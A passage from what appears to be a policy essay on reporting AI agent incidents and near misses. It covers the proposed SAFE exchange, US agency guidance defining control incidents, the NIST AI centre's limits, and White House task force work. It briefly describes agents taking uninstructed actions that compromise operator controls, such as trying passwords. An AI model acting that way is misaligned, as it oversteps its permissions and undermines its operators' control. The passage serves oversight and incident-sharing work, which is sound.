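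The industry proposal closest to ASRS is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance announced on 4 August. Its draft principles include confidential reports of incidents and near misses, prompt notice to affected organisations and independent governance that no single company controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. SAFE might also publish tests and detection rules so that recipients could check their own systems for reported failures. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects near misses to be its most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news. SAFE was still a proposal when announced, and most of the Forum's members are outside the alliance, though they could join the exchange separately if its final rules allowed it.

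Government guidance has recently moved closer to covering near misses. On 16 October three US agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. Such an incident "may or may not affect an external party". The password case would probably qualify, even though it falls outside California's definition and probably the EU's. The agencies reserve the term "near-miss" for events that almost became control incidents, such as an agent trying a password that doesn't work.

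National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* recommends that developers, after meeting any legal duties, share incidents and near misses with specialist centers at NIST and the National Security Agency, and pass lessons on to other developers and testing firms. This is the right route for a warning, but the practices are voluntary and addressed to companies, so they do not oblige the two centers to alert anyone. The guidance also does not discuss legal privilege, which can keep some internal investigations out of court, and a cautious lawyer might advise waiting before sharing.

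The center at NIST is the government's AI institute, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Like NASA, it studies the technology but does not punish companies. Its staff could reproduce a reported failure and write an alert that engineers could use. However, it has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, has no permanent director, and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to a White House office.

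That arrangement could bring CAISSI more money and influence. It could also make developers worry about who would read a confidential report, much as pilots once worried about the FAA. An independent organisation could hold the reports and give CAISSI only anonymous technical details, though CAISSI's staff might still guess which company a report came from.

In the longer term, NIST also plans to examine what information companies need to share about AI incidents and to set up a community in which they can exchange lessons, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) notes that these plans follow a workshop in May that drew more than 400 people. Such a community could help its members agree on the form of an alert, but exchanging lessons at meetings does not replace sending a warning the next day.

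At a 12 November meeting of the White House's AI task force, vice chair Emil Michael described progress on national standards for how developers report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Members also discussed how infrastructure companies could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, but the administration's account of the meeting does not mention similar protection for developers. CISA, the agency with the most experience of turning companies' reports into warnings, was not on the task force in early November, as Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force*. Experts told Geller that CISA's absence could make it harder for the task force to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure.
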